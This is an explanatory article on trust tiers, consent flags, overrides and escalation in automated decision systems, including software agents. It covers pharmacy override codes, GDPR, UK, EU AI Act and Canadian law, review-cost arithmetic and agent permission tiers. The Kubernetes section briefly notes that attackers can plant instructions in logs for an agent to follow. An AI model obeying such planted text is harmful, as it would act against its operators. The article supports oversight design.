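# Human override, consent records and delegated authority in automated decision systems

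## What overrides, consent flags and trust tiers do

Many organisations let software make decisions such as whether to pay a benefit claim, block a card payment, reject a prescription or send an email on somebody's behalf. The software usually settles the cases that look low-risk and passes the rest to a person. Such a system needs trust tiers, which set how much the software may do alone; consent flags, which record what people have agreed to or refused; and overrides, which let a person replace, block or stop what the software recommended or was about to do.

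### One claim from input to appeal

In this hypothetical example, an agency gives hardship grants to people who cannot pay their bills. It receives 10,000 claims a month, and its model rates 8,000 of them low-risk and 2,000 high-risk.

A claimant fills in a form and uploads her payslips, and the system adds what the agency already holds about her. She is the *affected person*, meaning the decision is about her but she neither runs the system nor checks its work. The model turns all this information into a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that settling the claim without a closer look would go wrong. The agency has to decide what counts as going wrong and how high a score is too high.

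The score places the claim in a *trust tier*, a class of cases or actions for which the system has a stated degree of authority. The agency has two tiers. In the *automatic tier*, the system acts without a person deciding the individual case, so 8,000 claims a month go through without an official reading them. In the *review tier*, a person, the *reviewer*, must decide before the outcome takes effect. An *escalation* is the transfer of a claim from the system to a reviewer, or later from the reviewer to someone with more authority. The arrangement is attractive because reviewers face about 100 claims a day instead of 500, based on twenty working days a month.

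A claim with a low score cannot always take the automatic route. The law may require a person to make some kinds of decision, and the claimant may have refused to let software decide. The system reads her refusal from a *consent flag*, a field that shows whether a person has agreed to, or refused, automated handling or a particular action. The flag holds little more than a yes or a no. The *consent record* is the evidence behind it: who agreed, to what, on what information, when, and until when.

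If the claim scores high and the system recommends a refusal, the reviewer can accept the recommendation or pay the grant anyway, which is an *override*. Stopping a payment that the automatic tier was about to send is also an override. The log records the recommendation and the reviewer's decision. A well-kept system also logs a *reason code*, an entry from a fixed list that explains why the reviewer departed from the recommendation. If a claim cannot wait, for example because a family faces eviction tonight, an official may use *emergency access* to bypass the normal check. The agency records each use and reviews it afterwards.

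Finally, the claimant gets a letter, and she can appeal to a person if she thinks the decision is wrong. For the 8,000 claims decided automatically, an appeal may be the only time anybody looks at the case, unless the agency also selects some for checking.

Escalation needs more exact triggers than "when in doubt". *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) gives examples for a software agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agent stops if chart data stay missing for two hours, if a system becomes unavailable or if a clinician overrides it. When its medication and insurance components produce conflicting results, it may not choose between them, and after a set number of attempts the conflict goes to a clinician. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme in consultation with two senior practitioners and have not yet tried it on a working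 system, so it shows what a designer can specify in advance but not how well the triggers work.

### Two meanings of "override code"

In American pharmacies, the term "override code" means something quite different from what most people probably imagine, which is something like the PIN a supervisor enters to get past a block on a supermarket till.

When a pharmacist submits a prescription claim, the payer's software compares it with the patient's other medicines and conditions, a check called drug utilization review (DUR). The *NCPDP DUR Reference Guide* from MedImpact, a drug-benefit manager, divides the possible responses into hard rejections, which the pharmacy cannot override and which usually require prior authorization; soft rejections, which it can override; and messages that need no answer. Alabama Medicaid's *Responding to DUR Outcome Rejects* (2026) lists high doses, early refills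 and drug interactions among the conflicts that a pharmacy can resolve itself. In California, Medi-Cal Rx's *NCPDP Reject Code 88 DUR Reference Guide* (2022) tells pharmacists to use professional judgement and submit the override once they have reached an informed decision.

To override the software, the pharmacist fills in three coded fields that record the conflict it detected, the action the pharmacist took and the outcome. Gainwell Technologies' *DUR Override Codes Panel* (2022), a job aid for Mississippi's Medicaid programme, lists the permitted entries, such as DA for a drug-allergy conflict and AT for additive toxicity. These are reason codes, meant to inform later readers, so they don't need to be secret as PINs do.

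Some payers make it harder to enter override codes without thinking. In New York, NYRx's *Top Edit Resource* (2026) requires the conflict code in the override to match the one returned with the rejection, so a pharmacist cannot clear a duplicate-therapy alert by citing a different problem. Washington State's Administrative Code (*WAC 182-530-5050*) requires pharmacies to keep documentation that justifies their use of override codes, and to get prior authorization when no code is appropriate.

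Houston Methodist's *Epic Training* (2020), a hospital training sheet, uses both meanings within a few lines. It marks the DUR error "Pharmacist Only", which specifies who may override it. The pharmacist then types 440 in the Overrides field, which opens a window with three fields for recording why. The override is restricted by the pharmacist's role rather than by a secret passcode, since every trainee can read the 440 in the instructions.

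If a system keeps a single "override code" for each event, an auditor can find out either that the person was entitled to override the check or why they did so, but not both.

### Three kinds of yes

Something similar happens with permission. A database column called "consent" or "approved" can hold any of three answers, and they come from different people.

In the grant example, the claimant gives the affected person's consent to automated handling when she agrees that software may decide her claim. A volunteer at an advice centre who uses an AI agent to fill in her form gives a user's authorization by telling the agent to submit it. At the agency, a reviewer who reads the claim and allows the payment gives a reviewer's approval. Each person can agree or refuse independently of the others. The reviewer may approve a claim whose claimant never agreed to have software handle it, and a claimant's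 consent is not evidence that her claim is sound. If all three answers are stored in one field, the latest overwrites the others, and nobody can tell afterwards who gave it.

The user who approves an AI agent's action need not be human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, and counts other AI agents as possible users. An authorization field may therefore record an approval that no person gave directly.

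Even a careful specification can leave unclear whose authorisation is needed. In the hospital example of Arora and colleagues, the agent may not keep information that identifies a patient beyond the episode of care "unless authorised", which leaves open whether the patient, the clinician or the hospital must authorise it. The example assigns sign-offs only to clinicians and has no entry for whether the patient agreed to have an agent coordinate the discharge.

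### Tiers of cases and tiers of actions

"Low-risk" can describe a case or an action. The grant agency's model sorts cases by whether the claim looks ordinary. Designers of software agents more often sort actions. For them, reading a file is low-risk and deleting it is not, regardless of whom the file is about.

The hospital agent's rules are a complete example of how to sort actions. The agent may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists without review. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order, even if someone tells it to. These rules don't depend on how ill the patient is.

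One reason to sort actions is that some cannot be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible actions, which call for stricter controls than reversible ones such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. The paper also lists how much effort it takes to check the result as a factor, since work that a machine can verify requires less trust in whoever did it. Under this scheme, a task that only reads data can still carry risk, because drawing on a lot of sensitive context exposes more private information.

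The grant agency needs both kinds of tier. One plausible setting, as invented as the rest of the example, would be this:

| Action | Low-risk claim | High-risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's file | System alone | System alone |
| Pay the grant | System alone | Reviewer decides first |
| Delete the claimant's record | A person approves first | A person approves first |

Trust tiers need to classify both cases and actions. Tiers based only on cases would let the system take any action on the records of 8,000 people because their claims looked ordinary, while tiers based only on actions would let it pay a very unusual claim as readily as a routine one.

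### From undersea robots to software agents

Graded authority for machines is a much older idea than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles that can do part of the work themselves under a human operator's supervision. Their ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone, became the standard way to discuss graded authority.

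A single scale poorly describes a system that automates one part of a job and not another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the grant agency's review tier, software gathers the documents and scores the claim with no human help, a person makes the decision, and software sends the money. The person makes that decision from documents the software selected and a claim it has already scored.

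In a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable site, Ben Shneiderman objects that one-dimensional levels only describe situations where more automation must mean less human control. He also quotes Sheridan, who was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still uses levels, defining five for programming work and matching them to ranges on the 1978 scale.

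AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Feng and colleagues define the levels for these agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan; the agent acts on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
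| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials and approves or rejects consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

The right-hand column is in effect a list of overrides that shrinks until only the off-switch remains at level 5. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility, auditability and human oversight separately among its ten principles for managing agents. The separation is useful because a level-5 user has an off-switch and a log but no part in any decision.

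Sources differ somewhat on what the levels measure. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a capacity, the agent's ability to operate without outside guidance. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision by developers about how far the agent should run without its user, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before each step. Trust tiers need the second definition, because a test might show that the grant model could also settle the 2,000 high-risk claims, but the agency decides whether to let it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build in-house, uses the five user roles in this second sense and pairs higher levels with stricter controls.

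### Automation bias

All of this assumes that a person with the power to decide will actually decide. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and linked it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. The factors they discuss include workload and the machine's reliability. Reliability is arguably the awkward one, because a reviewer who has seen the system get it right fifty times in a row has good reason to trust it on the next case, even though it may be wrong that time.

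Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about level 4, where a disengaged user may approve whatever the agent proposes without scrutiny. They point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries risks close to those of one that does so without asking.

Two measures help to show whether human review is working. The *override rate* is the share of the system's recommendations that people override. The *catch rate* is the share of its wrong recommendations that a reviewer stops. If a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrides 10 of the correct ones, the override rate is 10 per cent, which looks like careful review, but the catch rate is zero. An organisation can calculate the override rate from its log, but to calculate the catch rate it has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

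## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Before the grant agency decides what score is too high, it has to find out which claims its model may not legally decide, whatever the score. Most of the laws don't list these decisions. They apply when an outcome matters enough to the affected person and nobody at the organisation had a real part in reaching it. Whether a rule covers a particular refusal therefore depends partly on what the agency's reviewer did with the file.

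### The EU ban and the score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

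*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, sets out the exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards of its own. Decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

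The word "solely" looks easy to get round. A lender can say that its clerk makes the decision and the credit score is only advice, while the company that sells the score can say that it never lends to anybody. A dispute of this kind reached the CJEU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how scoring works, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions, but the lender could not explain the score to the applicant.

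The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists the questions the judges sent back to the German court: whether the score had determined this particular refusal, whether an exception covered it, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automation.

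The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, which makes a review tier hard to design. But it establishes that a person's formal power to depart from a score isn't enough if the score determines the outcome in nearly every case. If an agency buys its risk score from a supplier, the supplier may itself be making automated decisions under Article 22. With an in-house model, no second organisation is involved, so the dispute is about whether the reviewer really decided.

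### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced it. The new law generally permits organisations to take significant decisions by machine alone, which the EU version prohibits. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

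The law still restricts automation in two cases. If a decision uses any special category data, such as health information, the organisation may automate it only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data used, or if a contract or law supports the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The organisation also may not automate a decision if its ground for using the data is "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance.

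Everything else depends on whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement", which the Act barely defines. It says only that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fills the gap in draft guidance. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person must:

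- review the decision at a point where the review can change the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

For a decision to count as human, the ICO expects real human involvement in that decision. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The grant agency can't turn 8,000 automatic payments into human decisions by having an official read 200 of them. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. In the draft's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, but a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

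The same section of the Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, which doesn't require human involvement to be "meaningful". Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that nobody ever presses would arguably satisfy that test, but it would fail the ICO's.

Under the draft, a system that merely applies a rule set by a human may also fall outside the restrictions on automated decisions, because it may not be making a decision at all. The ICO's example is a shop that has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept. An agency that paid everyone below a fixed income might try this argument, but the grant agency can't really use it, because its model evaluates each claimant and produces a score.

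The safeguards apply after the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is deciding, from human *intervention*, a review that the affected person requests afterwards. The reviewer needs the original data and any new evidence, and must have the authority to change the result. The organisation has one month to act on the request, and may take two more months if the case is complex. It should track how often reviews change the outcome, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

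None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. The ICO's list of work in progress, *Technology*, now gives "Winter 2026", and its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still calls the guidance forthcoming. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. An agency that builds its review tier around the ICO's five criteria is following the best reading available, but the standard could still change.

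### Oversight, two-person checks and logs in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Its human oversight rules cover systems that the law classes as high-risk, regardless of how any one claim scores. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

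Article 14 of the AI Act gives human overseers powers to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to use those powers in each case. Under its text, one competent official who monitors thousands of automatic payments and can halt them might be enough. GDPR Article 22 applies separately, so an agency can satisfy the AI Act's oversight rule and still make an unlawful automated decision.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a much stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A wide exception allows EU or national law to drop the second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas can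 do serious harm.

The Act imposes logging duties on both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the text, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric systems, the minimum log must identify the people who verified the match, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum period is six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

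Article 12 doesn't expressly require a reason code for each override, so a grant agency could keep a compliant event log and still be unable to say why an official rejected a recommendation. Article 26 also requires deployers to give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. Some deployers offer an organisation chart as proof. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that better evidence would name the reviewer and set out what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next.

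Most of these duties have yet to apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, which, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, include employment, migration and access to essential services;
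- **2 August 2028** for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

The grant agency falls under the earlier date. Article 22 applies to it already.

### Impact levels in Canada, denials and dismissals in California

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closest to a legal version of trust tiers. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels according to the likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment. The levels range from I, where effects are brief and reversible, to IV, where they are irreversible. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

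The level applies to the whole system, so a department can't treat its automatic payments as level II and its refusals as level III just because claims receive different scores. If a hardship-grant system were assessed at level III, the department would have to stop paying any claims automatically, even those that look most ordinary.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, taking into account the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

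The law on dismissals is less settled. California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Supporters tried again in 2026, so employers need to check the new bill's status. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will generally require covered businesses that use automation in place of human judgement for dismissals to either let workers opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer could still use software alone to dismiss a worker who neither opts out nor appeals.

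### Whether machines may grant and people must refuse

The grant agency would probably prefer a law that lets software approve claims but allows only people to refuse them. A wrongly paid grant costs the agency money, while a wrong refusal hurts someone who already can't pay her bills. California's insurance rule is close to this, since it lists denial, delay and modification but not approval. However, its next sentence reserves determinations of medical necessity for licensed professionals without mentioning the outcome, so a cautious insurer might not treat automatic approvals as entirely safe. The vetoed employment bill likewise covered discipline and dismissal, but not promotion.

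The general data protection laws don't cover only adverse decisions. The best evidence is in the UK Act, which has two definitions of a significant decision. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the decision must have an *adverse* legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The definition for everyone else omits "adverse". Parliament put both definitions in one section, so it is hard to argue that it meant the general rule to cover only adverse decisions. The ICO's draft accordingly lists both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with a legal effect.

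The EU text has no such contrast to settle whether approvals are covered. Verfassungsblog treats granting credit as well as refusing it as covered by Article 22, and cites the GDPR's explanatory Recital 71. But the recital's own example is an automatic refusal of credit, so it is rather weak support for including approvals. The wording of Article 22 is a stronger argument, because it refers to legal effects without requiring them to be harmful, and an award of public money plainly has a legal effect. The AI Act's Annex III is more explicit, and covers systems used to grant benefits as well as to reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

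Canada's rule on who decides also treats approvals and denials the same, although the directive originally required more explanation for denials. People probably use the UK safeguards more often after denials too, because a claimant who got what she asked for has little reason to demand a human reviewer.

Dividing decisions into approvals and refusals is also inadequate when the system awards less than the claimant requested. If she applies for £500 and the system awards £200, the agency's records may show an approval even though she was refused £300. California's rule for medical care covers such cases by including the word "modify". The grant agency would need to write its own rule, and the safest is to count any reduced award as a refusal.

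### One payment and one refusal

Suppose the model rates one claim low-risk and pays it in full. It rates another high-risk and recommends a refusal, which a reviewer accepts.

| Rule | Automatic payment | Refusal by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Needs an exception, most plausibly a law authorising automated awards | Outside the ban if the reviewer really decides |
| UK Act | Allowed with the four safeguards, subject to the limits on sensitive data | Outside the automated-decision rules if involvement is meaningful |
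| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Needs effective oversight and logs, but no reviewer for each claim | Same duties |
| Canada's directive | Allowed at levels I and II only | Allowed at every level |

The payment needs more legal work than its low score suggests. An EU agency needs an exception even if the claimant is pleased with the result, and the contract exception fits a public grant badly. A UK agency faces fewer restrictions at first, but hardship claims often mention illness. If the claimant uploads a doctor's letter to explain why she stopped working and the model uses it, the restriction on special category data applies. The agency then has to meet one of the conditions or send the claim to a reviewer, however low the score. It also has to tell her how it reached the decision, even though she got the money.

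The agency has to be able to prove that the reviewer made the decision to refuse. Under the ICO's draft, it needs a record of how the reviewer was involved, and the reviewer has to be involved before the refusal takes effect. A reviewer who reads the payslips, considers the claimant's explanation and then agrees with the model has made a human decision, but one who confirms every refusal without opening the file probably hasn't. In that case, an EU court could follow the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the score as the decision. In the UK, the four safeguards would apply, and a refusal that drew on the doctor's letter would be unlawful unless it met one of the conditions.

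The score also decides which claimants must wait for a reviewer. Sending a claim to the review tier delays it without refusing it. A few days' delay may not be significant in the legal sense for most claimants, but it could be for a family that faces eviction tonight. The ICO's draft says that similar decisions can affect some people significantly and others not. Unless an organisation can confidently tell these people apart, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

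## Sorting cases by risk

Once the grant agency has set aside the decisions that the law reserves for a person, it still has to set the score above which any other case goes to a reviewer. Calling a reviewer only when the model isn't confident works badly, because confidence at best measures how likely a mistake is. The agency also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and whether anybody could undo it.

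### Confidence, loss and reversibility

Suppose an insurer's model rates two claims, one for $500 and one for $5,000, as sound with 98 per cent confidence. If that figure is accurate, the chance of error is 2 per cent for both, but a mistake on the second claim costs ten times as much. Because both claims have the same confidence score, any cut-off based on that score alone treats them alike. With a cut-off of 95 per cent, the insurer pays both automatically, and with a cut-off of 99 per cent, it sends both to a reviewer.

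The model's stated confidence may also differ from how often it is right about similar claims. To check, the insurer has to investigate a batch of claims that the model scored at 98 per cent and count the mistakes. If the model was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it is overconfident, and the insurer should use 10 per cent as the chance of error.

Being able to reverse a decision reduces the loss from a mistake, though often by less than it seems to. If the insurer can recover $3,000 of a wrongly paid $5,000 and the recovery costs $200, it loses $2,200. But it has to notice the mistake first, and people who are overpaid rarely appeal. If the insurer discovers only one wrong payment in ten, its average loss per wrong payment is still $4,720.

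### When a review pays for itself

The insurer can combine these considerations into a rule if it has four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the system's recommendation is wrong;
- *L*, the loss if a wrong recommendation takes effect, after any recovery;
- *r*, the reviewers' catch rate;
- *c*, the cost of one review.

If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer looks first, the insurer pays c every time and still loses L on the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Review is worth having when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves a short condition:

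**Review the case when p × r × L > c.**

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose a review costs $8 and reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes. A review then saves money on average when the expected loss, p × L, is above $13.33 (8 ÷ 0.6). The $500 claim has an expected loss of $10, so the insurer should pay it automatically. The $5,000 claim has an expected loss of $100 and should go to a reviewer.

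By the same rule, the insurer should accept a decision without review only if the chance of error is at most c ÷ (r × L), which is 2.67 per cent for the $500 claim and 0.27 per cent for the $5,000 claim. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time is therefore accurate enough to decide the $500 claim without review, but not the $5,000 claim.

If reviewers catch only 15 per cent of mistakes, the expected loss at which an $8 review breaks even rises from $13.33 to $53.33 per claim. The table gives the loss that the review prevents on claims with a 2 per cent chance of error.

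| Claim | Expected loss | Prevented at r = 0.6 | Prevented at r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $6 | $1.50 |
| $2,000 | $40 | $24 | $6 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $60 | $15 |

With weak reviewers, the $2,000 claim moves to the automatic tier, because the insurer would spend $8 on a review to prevent a loss of $6. The insurer could instead improve its reviews. If reviewers could get back to 60 per cent by taking twice as long, at $16 a review, the $2,000 claim would be worth reviewing again, and the net gain from reviewing the $5,000 claim would rise from $7 to $44.

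Reviewers also sometimes stop claims that the system was right to pay. If q is the chance that a reviewer overrides a correct recommendation and M is the cost of doing so, review pays when p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × q × M. Suppose that reviewers wrongly stop 5 per cent of good claims and that each mistake costs the insurer $100 in complaints and rework. At a 2 per cent chance of system error, this adds $4.90 to the cost of each review and raises the expected loss needed to justify review to $21.50. A $1,000 claim, with an expected loss of $20, is therefore no longer worth reviewing.

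L and M are harder to set for the grant agency, where a wrong override can leave an eligible claimant unable to pay rent. If the agency counted only its own budget, a wrong refusal would look like a saving, so whoever sets L and M also decides whose losses count.

The rule has other limits. It works on averages, so it would let a system act alone when there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of only $10, even if the insurer couldn't survive the loss. It also applies to one case at a time, but 8,000 claims with an expected loss of $10 each have a total expected loss of $80,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists the lack of limits on the sum of many small actions among the main gaps for software agents. Finally, p can change after the insurer has measured it. The insurer has to keep reviewing a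 sample of cheap claims, even though those reviews cost more than they save, to find out if the model has got worse.

The amount of review can also vary with risk. A Swedish mammography trial used risk scores to decide whether one radiologist or two would read each scan. The same arithmetic applies to the second reader, with r as the share of the remaining mistakes that she would catch.

### Thresholds for software agents

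For software agents, Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose an authorization threshold that rises with the severity of the action. The agent estimates the probability that an action fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and falls within the agent's authority. It may act alone only if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least α(R), where R is the severity of the action and α never falls as R rises. Small doubts about each condition add up. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 96 per cent.

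The fourth condition is another reason confidence is a poor criterion. In one of Armesto and Kolb's examples, a legal assistant drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it. The assistant's confidence in the wording has no bearing on whether it may send the clause.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how steeply the threshold should rise. One answer comes from the review rule, under which the agent should act alone when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c ÷ (r × L). With the insurer's review cost (c) of $8 and catch rate (r) of 60 per cent, the threshold is 97.3 per cent for a possible loss (L) of $500, 99.73 per cent for $5,000 and 99.97 per cent for $50,000. The last figure allows about one mistake in 3,750 actions, and few organisations will have enough comparable cases to check an estimate that precise.

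In practice, a designer may do better with fixed limits, which don't require the agent to estimate a probability. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent can rebook a trip without asking if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise it must escalate. Within those limits, it can also place a releasable hold on a fare. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, and both authors are executives at a company that develops agent software, so the limits are a design idea that still needs testing.

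*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an *approval gate* that also works without probabilities. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person, including actions nobody anticipated. The designer sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission tiers of this general kind. Huang and Zhou warn that with coarse categories the software interrupts people over safe actions, while very fine categories are a burden to maintain.

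Where an agent acts can matter as much as what it does. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) sets tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The tiers are laid out in a table, with types of action as rows and, as columns, the environments where engineers write software, test it before release and run it for real users.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
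|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The command to restart a service is the same everywhere, but a bad restart causes a small loss on a developer's test copy and a potentially large one when customers are using the service. The bottom right cell deals with the one-in-a-million problem by preventing the agent from deleting anything in production, so nobody has to judge whether the expected loss justifies a review. Most repairs can go through the second row, where the agent does the work and a person decides whether to use it.

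The table is too coarse to use on its own. Changing how many copies of a service are running is an ordinary action, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down, so Narasimha forbids that value separately. Reading is also riskier than its place in the top row suggests, because an attacker can plant instructions in a log for the agent to follow. The design still allows automatic reading because other controls limit what a misled agent can do next. Narasimha hasn't measured how well any part of the design works.

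Rules for single actions can also miss a forbidden combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a user who may draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but may not do both in the same transaction. The agent, or the software around it, has to check the sequence of actions as well as each action.

### One-way automation in Canada's visa system

Another way to divide the work is by whether a decision grants or refuses a request. In *one-way automation*, software may grant a request but only a person may refuse it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) processes visitor visas along these lines. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) dates the system to 2018, when it covered applications from China and India. In January 2022, IRCC announced that the system would cover every visitor-visa application from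 outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

The software sorts applications by complexity. If an application is routine, for example because the applicant has had approval to visit Canada in the past ten years, the software can approve their *eligibility*. An officer then assesses *admissibility*, which includes security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that the officer can overturn the software's eligibility decision at this stage. For all other applications, officers decide both eligibility and admissibility. The software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

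IRCC reports that the system assesses eligibility 87 per cent faster for non-complex files. That figure measures speed at one step, so it doesn't show how much sooner applicants get an answer or whether the approvals are right.

IRCC's assurance that an officer makes the final decision holds for visitor visas but not for every application it processes. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software gives some applications final approval, the electronic travel authorization and an emergency scheme for people from Ukraine.

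The published impact assessments describe the safeguards. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the assessment for visitor visas, which places the system at level II of Canada's four impact levels. According to the assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules and don't receive the system's analysis. The assessment also describes bias tests, audit trails and override logs, many of which the department doesn't publish. The model is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Reviewers from the National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

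That peer review dates from 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the directive Canada adopted in 2019. As a more useful continuing check, IRCC sends a percentage of the applications selected for automatic approval to officers for a full review. Any automatic tier needs this kind of sampling, but its value depends on how many applications IRCC sends and whether the officers know why they received them.

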